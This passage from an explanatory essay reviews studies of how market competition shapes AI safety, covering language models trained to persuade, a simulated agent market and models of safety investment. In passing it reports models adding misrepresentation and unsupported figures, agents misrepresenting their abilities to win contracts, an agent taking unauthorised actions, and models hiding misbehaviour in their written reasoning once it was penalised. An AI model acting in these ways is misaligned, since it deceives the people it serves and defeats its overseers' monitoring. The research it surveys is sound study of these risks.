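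California had withdrawn permission for one of Waymo's driving abilities and left the rest in place. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A regulator could also approve a home robot's abilities separately, for instance by allowing it to fetch a jumper before allowing it to carry boiling water.

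Waymo also publishes data on its crashes. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and outsiders can use the published data to dispute that comparison. No such figures exist for humanoids in homes. California acted against Waymo over near misses, while the alleged near miss at Figure's refrigerator became public only because an engineer sued.

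Cars endanger strangers who never agreed to the risk, and their mistakes happen in front of witnesses, which are good reasons to regulate them more strictly than home robots. A home robot mostly endangers the people who live with it, though children and visitors don't choose it either. American product safety law can still force a recall once a dangerous product is on sale. 1X will probably eventually have records somewhat like Waymo's, because a company that trains on operators' takeovers has to log them. But 1X doesn't need a permit from California to put a NEO in someone's home, and it can decide whether to publish those records.

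## Experiments and models of market selection, 2025 to 2026

When a real product sells well, it is hard to tell which of its traits made buyers choose it, as the comparison of Comet with ChatGPT Agent showed. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published three experiments and two mathematical models that largely avoid this problem. None covers always-on agents or home robots, but they help explain when competition makes products less safe and when it makes them safer.

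### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions told them to stay faithful to the source. For a sales pitch, training worked like this:

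1. The model writes two pitches for the same product.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays 20 shoppers with different personalities (one is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). Each shopper comments on both pitches and picks one.
3. The researchers keep the pitch that most shoppers preferred and discard the other.
4. They train the model to make pitches like the winner more likely. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the shoppers' comments.

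OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings in a similar way before its flattering update, though only as one signal among several.

The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to look for problems in the writing. The table shows the results for text feedback, with the third column giving how far the trained model's win rate was above 50 percent.

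| Setting | Model | Gain in points | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
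| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also increased, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. Some of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material, and one post changed a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from two different ways of training Llama, and the version that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7 percent more deceptive. The 14 percent rise means about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. This increase could easily be noise, since GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches in three checks of the untrained model. The evidence from Qwen's social media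 posts is much stronger. The share with unsupported figures nearly tripled, and that share hardly varied between checks.

Success and deception did not always increase together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold barely any better, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported figures. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but unsupported election figures did not.

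They also tested the sales pitches on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's description 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. But the participants spent no money and received no product. A real customer whose silicone case turned out to be hard plastic could return it and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore tests what persuades people before they own a product. At that stage, students in the feature fatigue studies wanted more features than they later liked.

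### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied selection without an audience. They ran populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each question. In every round, all 20 got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The population then changed as follows:

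1. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.
2. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but each token the agent wrote (a word or part of one) cost one unit.
3. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market.
4. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a new version of its prompt.

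This meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The agents couldn't plan for any of it because they had no memory and were not told about the payments or whether their answers were right. A neutral version, with no payments and two agents chosen at random to leave each round, showed how much the prompts would change through rewriting alone. Each version ran ten times for 25 rounds.

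| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral version weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting tends to make prompts more careful. If so, part of the rise to 94 percent came from rewriting rather than selection, and the fall to 10 percent happened despite this tendency.

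The payment rules explain why the markets changed so quickly. With fines, an agent that is right 37 percent of the time loses 215 units a round on average and needs 80 percent accuracy to break even. With token charges, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and breaks even at 100 tokens. In the last round, the average agent wrote 160 tokens and was still losing money, so there was still pressure to write less. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every surviving agent descended from the same founder. Their prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

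Claude multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The market neither rewarded nor penalized wrong answers, but prompts that banned written working saved money, so they spread and wrong answers became more common.

### Traits that spread together

The covariance term of the Price equation shows how this happens. Let *x* be a trait that buyers reward and *y* a trait they ignore, and suppose that across the products on sale

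*y* = constant + *g* × *x* + unrelated variation

If the growth of a product's user base, *w*, depends only on *x*, then

Cov(*w*, *y*) = *g* × Cov(*w*, *x*)

When buyers' choices raise the average of *x* by one unit, the average of *y* changes by *g*, even if no buyer knows about *y*.

For example, grocery assistants might make 0.05 extra mistaken purchases a week for every order they place without asking. If people switch to more autonomous assistants and the average rises from two such orders a week to ten, mistaken purchases increase by 0.4 a week. A company can prevent much of this increase without persuading anyone to want less autonomy, by making automatic orders more reliable, which reduces *g*.

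Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test persistence or autonomy, but some earlier products suggest that selecting for either could also select for other traits. Wang and colleagues found with OpenClaw that the memory that makes an agent useful can also preserve false information. Buyers who prefer an agent that learns could therefore also be choosing one that is more likely to stay misled for months.

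The closest parallel for autonomy is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose persistence OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. If the same tendency produces both the persistence and the unauthorised actions, customers who reward finished jobs will also favour agents that exceed their authority. However, this is only one model, and customers never had the chance to choose it.

Useful traits can spread in the same way, as drop sensors did when people bought robot vacuums for clean floors.

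The link between brevity and wrong answers in the arithmetic market is also easy to break. The agents had no calculator, and with one they could have been both brief and right. The link between memory and false beliefs looks harder to break, because the models Wang and colleagues tested couldn't reliably tell good notes from bad ones.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving the agents in a simulated market a memory, paying only for finished tasks, and counting the false notes and unapproved actions in each generation.

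Deception can also spread because it wins business. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, and this won them more contracts. Checking bidders' past work might stop this, whereas a fine for wrong answers was enough in the arithmetic market.

The arithmetic market is a poor model of most consumer products, because people would soon stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. It is more relevant to qualities that customers can't check, such as whether an agent would resist prompt injection. The experiment also used only one language model, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. Their software changed prompts without any information about what the market paid for, which a real product team would have.

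### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied competition among people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. Each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The leader won 100 units, worth £2.

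Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything. At the end, the chance of a setback that wiped out the winner's earnings was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. By the paper's formulas, this is the average number of units a player would earn if both players made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
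|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, the players would do best if both stayed safe. But a player whose rival is always unsafe earns less by staying safe than by being unsafe too.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether their group's maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

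The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their first model had predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups was barely significant, and not significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also weren't very comparable, since South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

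The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one of the main analyses, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included first-round choices. All these findings came from exploratory work done after the original hypotheses failed. In the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, the effect of the rival's move was smaller and just missed significance.

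They also built a simulation in which players copy strategies that earn more. A player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*A − *f*B)))

where *f*A and *f*B are the two strategies' average earnings and *β* is how strongly earnings guide the choice. The simulation fitted the data best when *β* was only 0.01. At that value, a player would copy a strategy that earned 50 units more only 62 percent of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. This fits the finding that people paid surprisingly little attention to the size of the risk.

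The race included no customers and assumed that the fastest developer wins, which is most plausible where customers get locked in. It also made the winner bear all the losses from the risks it took. A company whose customers bear part of those losses would have even less reason to be careful.

### When competition pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a more hopeful account of competition. The paper models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces a fine or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

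The provider first decides how much training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, the agencies add training of their own, and finally they compete for sales. For each unit an agency sells, its cost is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with perfect training and *b* is the cost of accidents before any extra training. The agency's own training is *k* and the provider's is *n*. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the agency's work, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. (It has no connection with the *β* in the race experiment.)

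The agency chooses the *k* that makes its total loss as small as possible:

*A* × *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β* + *λk*

where *λ* is the price of training and *A* is how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise. The answer is to keep training until

*k* + *n*^*ρ* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

or to do none if the provider has already supplied that much.

Competition matters because it raises *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Taking that business benefits the agency but not the industry, so each agency invests more in safety than it would if they all decided together to maximise the industry's profit. In Tsoy's equations, competition multiplies *A* by (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*), where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ* is how similar their services are, from 0 to 1. With five agencies and *γ* = 0.8, the multiplier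 is about 3.7. If *β* is 1, their safety level is then about 1.9 times what they would choose together.

More competitors don't always make products safer, because each agency then sells less, gains less from reducing its costs, and so buys less training.

The provider may also invest too little, because it can't collect the full value of its training through fees. If it charges a flat subscription and gets half the benefit, and *ρ* is one-half, it does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies also do some training, they make up the difference, so customers get the same level of safety but the industry pays more than necessary for it. If the agencies leave all the training to the provider, its underinvestment can make the product less safe.

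The model also allows a comparison of what regulators could do.

| Measure | Effect on the safety of the finished product | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the agencies' products | Increases if the required minimum is higher than what agencies already provide | Agencies earn less and may stop using AI |
| Audits of the provider's model | No change if agencies simply do less training themselves, but a high enough minimum raises it | A very strict rule could drive the provider out |
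| Larger fines for accidents | Increases because *b* rises | Lower profits, so slower adoption |
| Subsidies for agencies' training | Increases because *λ* falls, if agencies do any training | Public money |
| Subsidies for the provider's training | Increases if agencies do none themselves | Public money |

When *β* is 1 and the agencies do some of the training, either doubling the cost of accidents or halving the price of that training raises safety by 41 percent. Fines take money from the industry and subsidies give it money, so the choice between them partly depends on how much a government wants people to use the product. For audits, the model assumes that inspectors do their job perfectly, which is doubtful given Anderson's experience of companies choosing their own evaluators. Tsoy notes that weak safety rules could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, but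 finds no such effect in this one.

Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing in this model, because the provider raises its fee to cover the cost. New liability encourages training by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages training by making the whole business less profitable.

The hopeful result depends on accidents costing firms money. If customers and regulators trace only one accident in four back to the agency, *b* falls to a quarter of its value and, when *β* is 1, the level of safety halves. The company in the earlier example faced the same problem when choosing between a visible feature and a protection that buyers can't verify.

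Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a product less useful. That is reasonable for a chatbot that stops giving legal advice, but not for OpenClaw, where protecting its memory also blocked most legitimate updates. The model covers minor accidents but not catastrophes.

### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether AI systems would keep helping people if the fastest-growing systems took over. Their model groups AI systems that share the same technology into lineages. Each system either uses all its resources for growth or uses a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people. The paper calls systems that provide the service "aligned".

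Now and then, a failure hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore some of the systems. They restore an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so at *s* = ½ they can't tell the difference. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each training cycle and *f* the share of systems that are aligned. If people give no other rewards, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

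*p* × log[(1 − *s*)*h*H + *h*A + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*H] + (1 − *p*) × log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

where *h*H is people's capacity to restore systems, *h*A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, and *m* is normal growth. The first part covers failures and the second covers normal cycles. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies over time, so a single wipeout cancels any number of good years. Helping people works like insurance. It slows growth in normal cycles but makes recovery more likely.

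Selection favours the share of aligned systems that makes this growth rate as high as possible:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*A/*h*H) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows when people help the wrong systems and when the lineage can recover without them. Here are some results for a 2 percent chance of failure and a service that uses 5 percent of a system's resources.

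| How accurately people choose (*s*) | Lineage's own recovery capacity, relative to people's | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% |
| 90% | None | 28% |
| 90% | One-fifth | 3% |
| 75% | None | 0 |
| 100% | One-half | 0 |

Lo and Zhao use "autonomy" to mean the ability to recover without people, which is different from acting without approval. Selection favours autonomy once investing in recovery benefits a system more than earning people's help. The number of AI systems can also outgrow people's capacity to restore them, which weakens the incentive to help even if the technology stays the same.

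Regular rewards work much better than rescue. If people add a fraction *B* to a system's normal growth when they reward it, selection favours complete alignment whenever

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

With a 5 percent cost, people who choose correctly 90 percent of the time need a reward of 6.25 percent, while those who choose correctly 60 percent of the time need 25 percent. This part of the model fits a monthly subscriber better than the part about restoring failed systems does.

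Lo and Zhao show that careful choosers can die out, because choosing accurately takes effort and also benefits people who never check anything. One solution is to share the work, as Consumers Union did when it tested seat belts for everyone. Strict penalties can also fail, because imperfect inspectors may favour systems that only look compliant. The paper cites research in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

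All of this is theory without data, and the numbers in the tables are illustrative. Users sometimes save a product, as when protests brought back GPT-4o, but those users valued its warmth and familiarity more than its safety.

### Why the results differ

The five works differ in their assumptions about who is harmed by a failure and whether anyone notices it, so they disagree less than they seem to.

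| Work | Who bears the loss | Who can see the problem | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Customers, voters and readers | Nobody in the audience, since it never sees the source | Persuasive writing |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | The agent if there are fines, otherwise whoever needed the answer | The market, but only if there are fines | Accuracy or low cost |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The developer that took the risk | Both developers | Speed |
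| Tsoy | Firms that use the model | The firms, through their costs | Low costs, including fewer accidents |
| Lo and Zhao | People in general | People, with accuracy *s* | Fast growth, which people can influence |

The arithmetic market gives the clearest comparison because every version used the same language model and original prompt. Accuracy rose when agents paid for their mistakes and collapsed when they didn't.

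But making developers bear the loss isn't always enough. In the race experiment they did, and they could see the risk on the screen, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The main difference from Tsoy's model is that safety slowed these developers down, whereas it reduced the travel agencies' costs and helped them compete. The developer of an always-on agent could be in either position, depending on whether the agent's safeguards interrupt the user.

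Little of this evidence comes from real shoppers. The people who compared product descriptions for El and Zou came closest, but they never used what they chose. The shoppers in Tsoy's model respond to prices and ignore safety. Real customers can learn from experience and leave, as most of ChatGPT Agent's early users did. They also stay with products because switching is inconvenient, or use them because they came free with something else, and none of the five works accounts for either reason.

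Shoppers also can't easily reward one trait at a time. Meta could learn from a Muse user who leaves because the agent gave away their address, but it may see only a closed account. A user who stays because Muse is free and books restaurants well also rewards whatever it does with their address. In Lo and Zhao's terms, *s* could be high for convenience and close to one-half for privacy.

The simulated shoppers may become more realistic as people let agents do their shopping. El and Zou point out that one language model may then write the sales pitch while another decides whether to buy. A shopping agent could compare the pitch with the manufacturer's specifications more thoroughly than most people would. But if it reads only the pitch, it will be in the same position as the simulated shoppers in their experiment.
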